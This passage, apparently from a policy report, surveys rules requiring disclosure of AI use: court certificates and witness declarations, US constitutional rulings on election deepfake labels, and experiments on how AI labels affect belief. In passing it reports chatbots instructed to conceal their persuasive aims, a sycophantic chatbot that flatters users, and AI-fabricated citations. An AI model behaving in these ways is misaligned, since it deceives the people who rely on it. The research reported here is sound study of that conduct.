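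Dominguez Braswell replies in *Between hype and fear* (2026) that knowing a lawyer used AI does not tell her whether the filing is accurate. She also worries that a certificate can make a filing look more careful than it is. Her objection is sound for a single brief, but disclosure could still help a busy clerk decide which briefs to check first, if AI-assisted ones contain more errors. That works only if most people who use AI declare it, and in 2024 only four Federal Court filings included a declaration.

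*Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* makes a broader case against individual orders, arguing that they may discourage lawyers from using tools that cut their clients' costs. It also argues that requiring lawyers to identify the tool and the passage could expose legal strategy they are normally allowed to keep private. Carolyn Elefant, a lawyer who commented on the Fifth Circuit's proposal, asked whether reading AI's suggested wording and rejecting it counts as "using" AI. A bill in New York's legislature has the same difficulty. It would require an affidavit with every AI-assisted paper, and Paykin reads its definition of generative AI as covering spell-checkers, text recognition and a phone's calendar. The bill has no penalty for omitting the affidavit.

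The chilling effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. It should fall mainly on lawyers who read orders and follow them, and the Canadian figure suggests that these are few, or that they already avoid AI in their submissions. People without lawyers are the most likely to suffer. They account for most of the decisions in Charlotin's database, and they often turn to chatbots because they cannot afford anything else. They may not know that a particular judge has an AI order, and they may need a paid database to check a citation. Checking is easier in Canada, where the free service CanLII publishes most court decisions.

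### Checking the citations directly

If courts are mainly worried about fake cases, they could check for those instead of asking about AI. Walter proposes that filers attach a copy of every case they cite, and that the electronic filing system reject any citation without one. He argues that a hallucinated case could never pass because it has no text to attach, but the lawyer in *Mata* did produce the text of cases that did not exist. The system would therefore have to compare each copy with an official source, and the copies would then add little. Linking each citation to a public database would achieve much the same with fewer attachments.

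Software can already find some errors in legal briefs. Liu and colleagues built a test set of 1,300 excerpts from briefs, most of them from real federal appeals filed between 2012 and 2021, and planted five kinds of error in them. They had AI models look for the errors using legal databases and the web. GPT-5 did best, finding 82.8 per cent overall, but results varied widely by type of error.

| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
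|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The reference leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inexact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The model did poorly on page numbers because free databases often leave out the official pagination. The test measured how many planted errors the model caught, but a court would also need to know how often it flags correct citations, since a false alarm could delay a genuine claim. Still, the model caught every non-existent case in the test, which is more than any disclosure rule can guarantee. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools that check citations against real court records, so filers need not wait for the courts.

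A checker of this sort misses some mistakes. A misleading description of a real case is harder to catch than an invented case, and commercial legal research products make such errors too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that put these products' error rates at 17 to 33 per cent. Checking citations also reveals nothing about evidence.

### Witnesses and experts in England and Wales

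The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, made 15 recommendations in its final report of October 2026. It recommends that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. It rejects any general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in their arguments or name their tools, reasoning that they already answer for the accuracy of what they submit, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

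Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) explains that the working group wanted to ensure that witnesses give evidence in their own words. The council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), had already exempted transcription and spell-checking. Expert witnesses should declare when AI has shaped the substance of their reports, with enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. The council also asked for urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers, who had been outside the group's remit.

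This division follows what a court can check. A judge can quickly look up a citation but has no database showing how a witness would have told the story unaided. In one criminal case, for example, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would make a judge "weep when reading", according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The same report cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism search of judgments that found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

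False declarations are also hard to expose because they are difficult to check, and it is unclear what counts as AI "influencing" a statement. In *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, lawyers told Law360 that routine preparation and research might qualify. A witness who reads a chatbot's summary of old emails to jog their memory may not know whether to sign the declaration.

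The rule should work better for experts, because opposing lawyers can question them in court about how they reached their opinions. In November 2026 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped to lead the working group, urged experts at a London conference to begin disclosing without waiting for any new rule. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports her warning that those who fail to do so could face searching questions in cross-examination. In a family case that year, *Cornwall Council v M*, an independent social worker had used Copilot to produce a parenting assessment and other reports. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the evidence considerable weight. The judgment gives experts a reason to avoid AI, and perhaps also a reason not to disclose that they used it.

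## Constitutional rulings on compulsory AI disclosure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from censorship and from compelled speech, which is speech the government forces them to make. The Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that schools cannot make children salute the flag, and in 1977 that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on his number plate. The same protection may prevent a state legislature from making a satirist post a statement about AI, although a federal judge can make a lawyer sign one. Whether a compulsory AI label is constitutional depends largely on which test a court applies.

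### Three tests for compelled statements

Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a government to pass, the government must prove that its law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Courts apply this test to laws that single out speech by its topic or message, and they protect political speech most strongly. A law that compels a statement can trigger strict scrutiny even if the statement is true. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell people what share of past collections had reached the charities.

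Businesses get less First Amendment protection when a state requires them to disclose facts about their own services. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe litigation costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission. Under this ruling, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what an advertiser offers if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. A rule requiring a shop to disclose that its chatbot is software seems to meet this test easily.

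*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed the lighter *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to state in their advertisements that they were unlicensed. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. The Court held that this requirement drowned out the centres' own message and was too burdensome even under *Zauderer*.

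Courts review disclosure rules for election ads under an intermediate test called exacting scrutiny, which requires a disclosure to be substantially related to a sufficiently important interest. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, the rule that televised election ads must name their sponsor. Citizens United, a conservative group, had objected to giving up four seconds of every ad to a spoken disclaimer, since two of its ads lasted only ten seconds. The Court accepted the burden because voters benefit from knowing who is speaking to them.

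### California's law and the Harris parody

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and on 17 September he signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's own history of the case.

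One of the laws, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" election media likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* notes that the ban began 120 days before an election and in some cases lasted until 60 days after it. The law was mainly a ban, but it allowed satire and fakes that candidates made of themselves if they were labelled.

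Judge John Mendez, of a federal trial court in California, struck down AB 2839 on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He applied strict scrutiny because the law regulated speech by topic and punished fakes that hurt a candidate while allowing fakes that helped one. Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest, and pointed to the robocalls in Joe Biden's voice that urged New Hampshire voters to stay home in 2024. The law failed because California had less restrictive options, such as relying on defamation and privacy law, confining the ban to lies about when and where to vote, letting only injured candidates sue, or paying for fact-checking. AB 2839 instead let anyone who received a deceptive video sue, even over a repost.

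Mendez also found the law too vague. California had argued early in the case that a voter could think the Harris video was real, but at a later hearing its lawyer would not say whether the video broke the law.

California argued that the notice required on satire was like a sponsor's disclaimer and should face the milder test used for election disclosures. Mendez answered that satire is creative work, and that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. His second reason is open to challenge because the precedents he cited concerned pregnancy centres, charity fundraisers and social media companies, while *Citizens United* concerned election ads and used the milder test. A better argument for treating the two notices differently is that a sponsor's name tells viewers who is speaking, whereas an AI label comments on the speech itself, which a satirist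 may not want in the middle of a joke.

Mendez barred state officials from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs (Kohls, the satire site The Babylon Bee and the creator Kelly Chang Rickert), but not against anyone else.

### Hawaii's ban with a way out

Hawaii's Act 191 is a better guide to the disclosure laws in other states, because it let anyone publish an election deepfake that carried a disclaimer. From February of each election year until the general election, it was a crime to recklessly distribute one without a disclaimer. The Babylon Bee sued again, along with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident whose planned posts included an AI image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

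Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for them on 30 January 2026, three days before the ban was due to resume. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) follows much of Mendez's reasoning. Park applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech about candidates and ballot questions, treated broadcasters more leniently than ordinary people, and compelled non-commercial speech by requiring a disclaimer. She accepted the state's interest in honest elections but held that officials had not shown why fact-checking, voter education and existing defamation law would be inadequate.

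The evidence on those alternatives was mixed. The state's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert replied that the same is true of written falsehoods and that crowd-sourced fact-checks reduce their spread. Under strict scrutiny the government bears the burden of proof, so the speaker wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. A state with good evidence that labels work better than fact-checks would have a stronger case than Hawaii did.

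Act 191 also had faults that more careful drafting could avoid. It covered media made with any "digital technology", which it did not define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it applied even to a private message seen by one person. Park also held the law overbroad and vague, and she permanently blocked it (Calvert, 2026, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*). Axios still listed it as struck down in August 2026.

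### Why a readable label can drown the message

Both states tried to stop campaigns from hiding the disclaimer in tiny print. Hawaii required it to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the video's largest text. The disclaimer had to explain that the media had been manipulated by technical means and showed speech or conduct that did not occur.

If a video's headline, "VOTE GREEN OUT", spans the full width of the screen, a disclosure that satisfies the Hawaii rule, such as "This video has been manipulated by technical means and depicts speech that did not occur", needs eight lines at the headline's size. A widescreen frame has room for only four or five, so the creator would have to shrink the headline or drop the video. Mendez found that under California's size rule, too, the disclosure would fill the entire screen in many cases. He cited an earlier Ninth Circuit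 decision against San Francisco's requirement that health warnings cover 20 per cent of advertisements for sugary drinks.

Apart from the objection to its size, a compulsory notice "would kill the joke", in Mendez's words, because parody works by looking like the thing it mocks. This argument is weaker for Kohls than for most satirists, since he had labelled the Harris video as parody himself and it still drew a huge audience. But he chose the label's wording and placement, and a legal duty would have removed both choices.

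California offered to drop the size rule and keep the rest of the label. Mendez refused because the remaining duty would have applied to satirists and candidates but not to people who set out to deceive. He left open whether a modest label on all deceptive election media would survive. Hawaii's label covered both satirists and people who set out to deceive, but the law generally exempted broadcasters and many online services. Park applied strict scrutiny to the label. The label's size, those exemptions and the law's other faults make it hard to tell whether a small, uniform label would have survived.

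States therefore need AI labels that are large enough for voters to notice, but courts may reject labels that are too large. *Citizens United* suggests that a noticeable disclosure can survive, since the Court upheld a four-second spoken disclaimer that took up 40 per cent of a ten-second ad. A short AI notice read aloud would be hard to miss and would not cover any of the picture.

### The platform law and Minnesota's ban

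Newsom's other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, and then to remove or label it. Companies including the video platform Rumble and Elon Musk's X challenged the law. Mendez struck it down in August 2025 under Section 230, a federal statute that stops states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

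California appealed on 19 September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), Rumble and the creators ask the Ninth Circuit to uphold the Section 230 ruling or else to strike down AB 2655 under the First Amendment. The court could therefore settle the case without discussing labels. The issues in the brief concern only AB 2655, not AB 2839. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case history listed no decision as of August 2026.

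Minnesota's law is harsher than California's or Hawaii's, but it is still in force. According to AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, the law makes it a crime to knowingly distribute an election deepfake within 90 days of an election with intent to influence voters, even if the deepfake is labelled. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued in September 2024. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block the law while the case continued. She found that Franson had waited too long to claim an emergency and that the law did not appear to cover Kohls's videos, which he labels as parody. The Eighth Circuit appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026).

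X sued separately. Provinzino paused its constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over but let its Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she dismissed that claim too, for lack of standing. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her finding that X "is agnostic about a user's motivation" for posting a deepfake, and a platform with no intent to sway an election does not risk prosecution under the law.

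In the Minnesota case, Jeff Hancock, a Stanford misinformation expert, used GPT-4o to help draft a declaration supporting the deepfake law. The declaration cited two articles that do not exist. Judge Provinzino excluded it in January 2025 and suggested that a lawyer's duty of reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI.

| Law | Ban or label | Outcome | Ground | Appeal |
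|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Ban; satire and candidates' fakes of themselves allowed with a label | Blocked for the named plaintiffs, August 2025 | First Amendment; vagueness | Not among the issues in Rumble's appeal brief |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms must remove or label | Struck down, August 2025 | Section 230 | Before the Ninth Circuit |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Ban unless labelled | Struck down, January 2026 | First Amendment; vagueness | None reported |
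| Minnesota | Ban, labelled or not | Still in force | Delay and lack of standing | Eighth Circuit upheld refusal to block it, February 2026 |

The strictest of the four laws has survived for procedural reasons, so its survival does not show that bans are legally safer than labels. The laws that courts blocked tied the label to a ban, and nearly all the speakers who sued were satirists or platforms. None of these rulings involved an ordinary campaign committee objecting to a short notice on its own paid ad.

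### California tries again

By August 2026, California's legislators were again trying to regulate AI in campaigns, according to The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026). The newspaper's example was an ad in which Newsom operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that chooses Xavier Becerra as the next governor. The ad shows why such content is difficult to regulate, because it attributes invented words to a real politician but is plainly a political cartoon.

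Mendez's ruling suggests that a new law would be safer if it treated flattering and damaging fakes alike, used definitions that did not depend on guesses about "electoral prospects", let only people who had been harmed sue, and required the same modest label from everyone it covered. Drafters could also limit the law to paid advertising by campaigns, which would bring it closer to *Citizens United*. But it would then not cover independent creators such as Kohls, whose video prompted the legislation.

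California has a separate disclaimer rule for AI in campaign ads, which Kohls did not challenge. Adam Silver, who chairs the state's campaign regulator, said in Greenwood's *Q&A* (2026) that his agency had consulted campaign consultants and election lawyers and found a workable middle ground. He also conceded that the label changes how some voters interpret an ad, becoming "an intermediary between the recipient and the speaker", which an opponent could use in court. Research by the consultants' trade association had persuaded him of this.

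Laws in western states look the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Mendez and Park both relied on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision that applies strict scrutiny to compelled non-commercial speech. That precedent binds federal trial courts in Oregon but not in New York or Michigan.

### Why courts can demand what legislatures cannot

By contrast, Judge Wang rejected a challenge to compelled disclosure in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* (April 2026). The plaintiff argued that the AI certificate required by her standing order compelled speech, violated his rights to due process and equal protection, intruded on his private legal preparation and amounted to legislating from the bench. Wang called the arguments "without merit" and gave no further reasons. She was also ruling on her own order, so the decision carries little weight as precedent.

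The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues at The Volokh Conspiracy that courts have more power over speech in filings than legislatures have over speech elsewhere. Courts already make filers certify word counts, state when they served the other side, and disclose who funded a friend-of-the-court brief. They also forbid insults and inadmissible evidence, which a legislature could not ban from a newspaper. Volokh quotes precedent that a lawyer's free speech rights in the courtroom are "extremely circumscribed" and extends it to written filings. He thinks some hypothetical orders might go too far, such as one requiring every lawyer to put the Pledge of Allegiance in a brief.

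Litigants ask a judge to use public power, and the judge needs reliable information to decide whether to do so. The certificate goes to the court, and the filer can still criticise the judge or the order anywhere else. Campaign ads go to voters, who are supposed to judge politicians independently. When legislators regulate these ads, they regulate speech about themselves and their rivals, which is a good reason for courts to distrust them. Newsom condemned Kohls's video before signing the laws that Kohls challenged.

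Orders that demand more than Wang's may be easier to challenge. Judge Vaden's order requires filers to identify the passages that AI drafted. The objection that this exposes legal strategy is stronger than an objection based on compelled speech.

### Bots, anonymity and art

Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo made the best-known free-speech argument against bot disclosure rules in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). One of their worries is anonymity, which the Supreme Court protected in 1995 when it sided with an Ohio woman whom the state had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets. If officials accuse a prolific political account of being an undeclared bot, its owner may have to prove that a human writes the posts, and the obvious way to do that is to reveal their identity. This worry has probably grown since 2019, because AI now writes so fluently that officials are more likely to mistake a person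 for a bot.

Lamo and Calo also defend bots as a new medium for art and criticism. Some bots post poems or jokes, and part of the fun can be wondering whether a person is behind them. A label at the top would spoil that fun, much as it spoils parody. Lamo and Calo do not oppose all regulation but urge lawmakers to target particular harms rather than bots in general.

Neither concern applies strongly to a shop. Its name is on the website, so it has no anonymity to lose, and few people would consider its refund chat art. A notice that the chat is automated is a factual statement about the shop's own service, which *Zauderer* allows the government to require. SB 1001's rule on sales therefore looks constitutional. Its rule on influencing votes comes closer to protected speech, but is easier to defend because it applies only to intentional deception.

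Companion chatbots are a harder case because the conversation is the product. A company could argue that a reminder every three hours interrupts a story that an adult has paid for, much as a disclaimer interrupts a satirical video. A state could reply that the notice is true, brief and about the company's own product. The state's argument is stronger for minors, whom it has more reason to protect.

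Recent cases on business disclosure mildly favour the states. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a trial court refused to block a California law requiring AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and that the state is now defending that decision against Musk's company xAI. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but paused the duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. This resembles the division in *NIFLA*, where a business's facts about itself were easier to compel than statements about others. A notice that a chatbot is AI is the kind that is easier to compel.

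Disclosure rules for AI agents raise a constitutional question only when a government imposes them. The First Amendment does not stop Amazon from using its terms of service to require Perplexity's agent to identify itself, though other laws may apply. A statute requiring commercial agents to identify themselves as software would probably be upheld as a factual business disclosure. A statute that also required them to name the person they act for would be more open to challenge if it covered people who use agents to send anonymous political messages.

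### Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but permits restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society", so European judges ask whether a restriction is proportionate to its aim. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights narrowly upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio, a ban that an American court would almost certainly have struck down.

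The text of the EU's AI Act also addresses satire. For deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, it requires only a notice that such content exists, presented in a way that does not hamper the audience's enjoyment. A filmmaker might put the notice in the credits. This avoids the full-screen label that led courts to reject the American laws, but judges and regulators will still have to decide when a deepfake of a politician is evidently satire.

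## Experiments on whether labels change belief and persuasion

Hawaii lost in court partly because its officials could not show that fact-checking and voter education would not be enough. Much of the evidence on what labels do comes from experiments in which researchers randomly split volunteers into groups and show them all the same message, with an AI label for only some groups. Because the groups are assigned at random, a difference between them that is too big to be luck must come from the label.

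The researchers then measure whether people noticed the label, whether they think the message is accurate, how much their opinion on the issue changed, and whether they would share the message. One of these outcomes can change without the others. A reader may accept that AI wrote an argument for paying college athletes and still find it a good argument, because the label doesn't show that any figure in it is wrong. A viewer may realise that a picture is fake and share it anyway because it is funny.

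### Arguments and chatbots

For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans to read a short AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. They told one group that the message came from an "expert AI model", told another that a policy expert had written it, and told the third nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

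The messages persuaded people about equally well in all three groups. An earlier version of the paper, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), gives average gains in support of 9.4 points with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from −1.73 to 1.96. The AI label could therefore have reduced persuasion by up to about a fifth, but probably not by more. Accuracy ratings and willingness to share did not change significantly either, although 94.6 per cent of people who saw the AI label believed it.

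Two features of the study made a large effect unlikely. "Expert AI model" is a flattering description that no disclosure law requires. The messages were also accurate and full of evidence, so it was not a mistake to keep trusting them after learning their origin.

Some older studies seem to conflict with this finding. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that describes studies without pooling their results, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments credited to humans. But people can judge an argument unpersuasive and still be swayed by it, which is why Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after reading.

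Labels might work differently in a conversation than on a single message, and the EU's chatbot duty applies to conversations. In the last week before that duty began, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third group's card also quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

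| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it afterwards. But people already knew they were talking to an AI without it, since at least 98 per cent of every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Of those who saw no label, 29.5 per cent wrongly remembered one.

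That explanation leaves open whether a label would matter to someone who believed a human was typing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study by Boissin and others in which a conversation was about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was human or AI, so the label's effect may be small for such people too.

Disclosing the instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (interval 4.4 to 9.3). The experiment cannot show whether the reduction came from the stated aim, the method or the admission of concealment. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas real users could leave. A law based on this result would face the incentive problem described earlier, because a campaign that wants to persuade covertly has an incentive to describe its instructions misleadingly. The card also made people think worse of the campaign,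 which gives campaigns another reason to mislead.

Telling people about a chatbot's fault does not always weaken its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels with 2,610 participants, using a chatbot that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. A plain AI notice changed none of the measured opinions of the chatbot. Labels that described the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in it, but had limited effect on how far they followed its advice. One possible reason for the contrast with the British card is that the card told people which conclusion to be wary of.

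### Fake videos that viewers know are fake

Experiments now support the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's view that deepfake ads can work on people who know they are fake. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake in which a fictional official, John Carter, admits in a bar to taking a bribe. In the second of three experiments, 275 Americans watched the deepfake, a real version with an actor, or a control version in which slot-machine noise covered the confession. Some first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

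The table gives the share of viewers who judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

In the control group the share was 10.4 per cent. The specific warning therefore helped a good deal, but nearly half of those who read it still relied on the fake confession. Each figure in the table comes from 34 to 40 people and could be wrong by 10 to 17 percentage points.

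Many people who believed a video was fake were still influenced by it. In the first experiment, 75 people saw the specific warning and then the deepfake. Of these, 52 agreed that it was fake, but 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third experiment, which used a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still believed the confession.

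The warnings also weakened the effect of real evidence. Viewers who read the specific warning before the genuine video were less likely to judge Carter guilty, which shows how a politician might benefit from calling an embarrassing recording a deepfake. The general warning lowered judgements of guilt without making people more likely to think the video was fake, so it seems to have made them more doubtful without helping them judge what to doubt.

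Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may explain part of the result. Carter does not exist, and a participant might treat the video as part of a story, as a filmgoer considers a character guilty while knowing the film is invented. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave participants more context. In each of two experiments, 1,250 Britons read a 399-word account of a hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness blame a local politician. A warning reduced the politician's perceived guilt but left it well above the level among people who had only read the account. The case was still fictional, but the samples were much larger.

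In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the unflattering introduction together only halved the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep using false information after a correction because they have nothing to replace it with in their account of what happened. If so, a label on Blakeman's park video would work better if it also stated Hochul's position. A campaign will not volunteer its opponent's position, and a law requiring it to do so would compel much more speech than a short AI notice does.

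Fact-checks may have the same weakness. PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks made people less likely to think fake footage of politicians was real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, but that may be too late for a candidate attacked the weekend before a vote.

### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

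*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), an early study of label wording, tested headlines with 4,976 American and British participants. The AI label lowered perceived accuracy and willingness to share, whether the headline was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article, so part of the effect may have come from a misunderstanding that has since become less common.

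Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared labels that describe how content was made with labels that warn of harm. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. After an unrelated task, they rated their belief in the post's claim. The table gives the fall in belief compared with an unlabelled post, in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A fall of 0.14 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 44th, and a fall of 0.34 SD to about the 37th.

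| Label | Experiment | Fall in belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | First | 0.14 SD (0.03 to 0.24) |
| False | First | 0.23 SD (0.12 to 0.33) |
| Manipulated | First | 0.27 SD (0.16 to 0.37) |
| Altered and misleading | Second | 0.28 SD (0.18 to 0.38) |
| AI-generated and misleading | Second | 0.34 SD (0.24 to 0.44) |

The label "AI-generated" on its own hardly affected whether people said they would share the post. Intended sharing fell by 0.04 SD in the first experiment and 0.07 SD in the second, and either fall could be due to chance. In the first experiment, all three labels that did not mention AI reduced intended sharing.

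Labelling an image "manipulated" lowered belief about twice as much as labelling it "AI-generated", but gave people less information about how the image was made. New York's wording ("has been manipulated") may therefore protect voters from deception better than California's, while California's better serves their right to know that AI was involved. Combining the two messages worked at least as well as using either alone, though the combined effect was less than the sum of their separate effects.

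Before content can be labeled misleading, someone has to decide that it is. Few campaigns would call their own ads misleading. If officials decided, a court would probably see the label as a larger intrusion on speech than a factual notice about AI.

Not every experiment finds that harm wording is stronger. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users a mix of real and AI images and asked whether the events shown had happened. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered belief by almost the same amount, about 9 points on a 100-point scale. However, smaller text under "Misleading" also said that the image was made with AI, so the experiment did not test the word "Misleading" by itself.

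Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether learning where an image came from changes belief in what it shows. *It Works When It Works* found that labels on political images led people to think a human had been less involved, but did not affect whether they thought the content was true or would engage with it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label lowered the content's perceived accuracy and people's interest in a policy, but did not change their support for the policy.

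### What labels do to everything else

Labelling images as AI-generated can mislead people about whether the accompanying claims are true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 people by pairing true and false claims with human-made and AI images. As intended, labels reduced belief in false claims paired with AI images. But they also made people more hesitant to believe true claims paired with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images.

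*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 respondents in which labels lowered belief in true political posts and willingness to share them. In a Chinese experiment with 433 participants, labels on posts about food safety and disease reduced trust in true posts and increased it in false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*.

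Once people have seen some AI labels, they may take a missing label as a sign that content is genuine, which is called the implied authenticity effect. The idea comes from fact-checking research, where warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more inclined to believe the rest. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

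Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment to test whether labelling some posts makes people believe the unlabelled ones more. Each person saw 12 posts, six of them with AI images, and in the labelled groups three of those six carried a label. People who saw labels believed the unlabelled posts 1.9 points more than people who saw no labels (interval 0.6 to 3.1). Belief in real photographs was 2.4 points higher, which is a benefit because people should believe them. Belief in unlabelled AI images was 1.1 points higher, which could be chance.

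*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found a total effect near zero. According to its analysis, seeing labelled fakes made a later unlabelled fake look more authentic by comparison but also made people more suspicious in general, and the two reactions cancelled out. The balance could differ between platforms.

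### At what labelling rate the net effect turns

The German figures allow a rough calculation of when labels do more harm than good. Suppose a feed contains 100 AI fakes and a share r of them carry a label. A label lowers belief in a fake by 9.1 points, and the presence of labels raises belief in each unlabelled fake by 1.9 points. The average change in belief across all the fakes is

1.9 × (1 − r) − 9.1 × r.

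This is zero when r = 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 9.1), or about 17 per cent. The fakes become more believable on average below that rate and less believable above it. The last column repeats the calculation with 1.1 points, the estimate for AI images alone, in place of 1.9, which lowers the turning point to about 11 per cent.

| Share of fakes labelled | Average change, if unlabelled fakes gain 1.9 points | Average change, if they gain 1.1 points |
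|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| 10% | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| 17% | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 27% | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| 50% | −3.6 | −4.0 |
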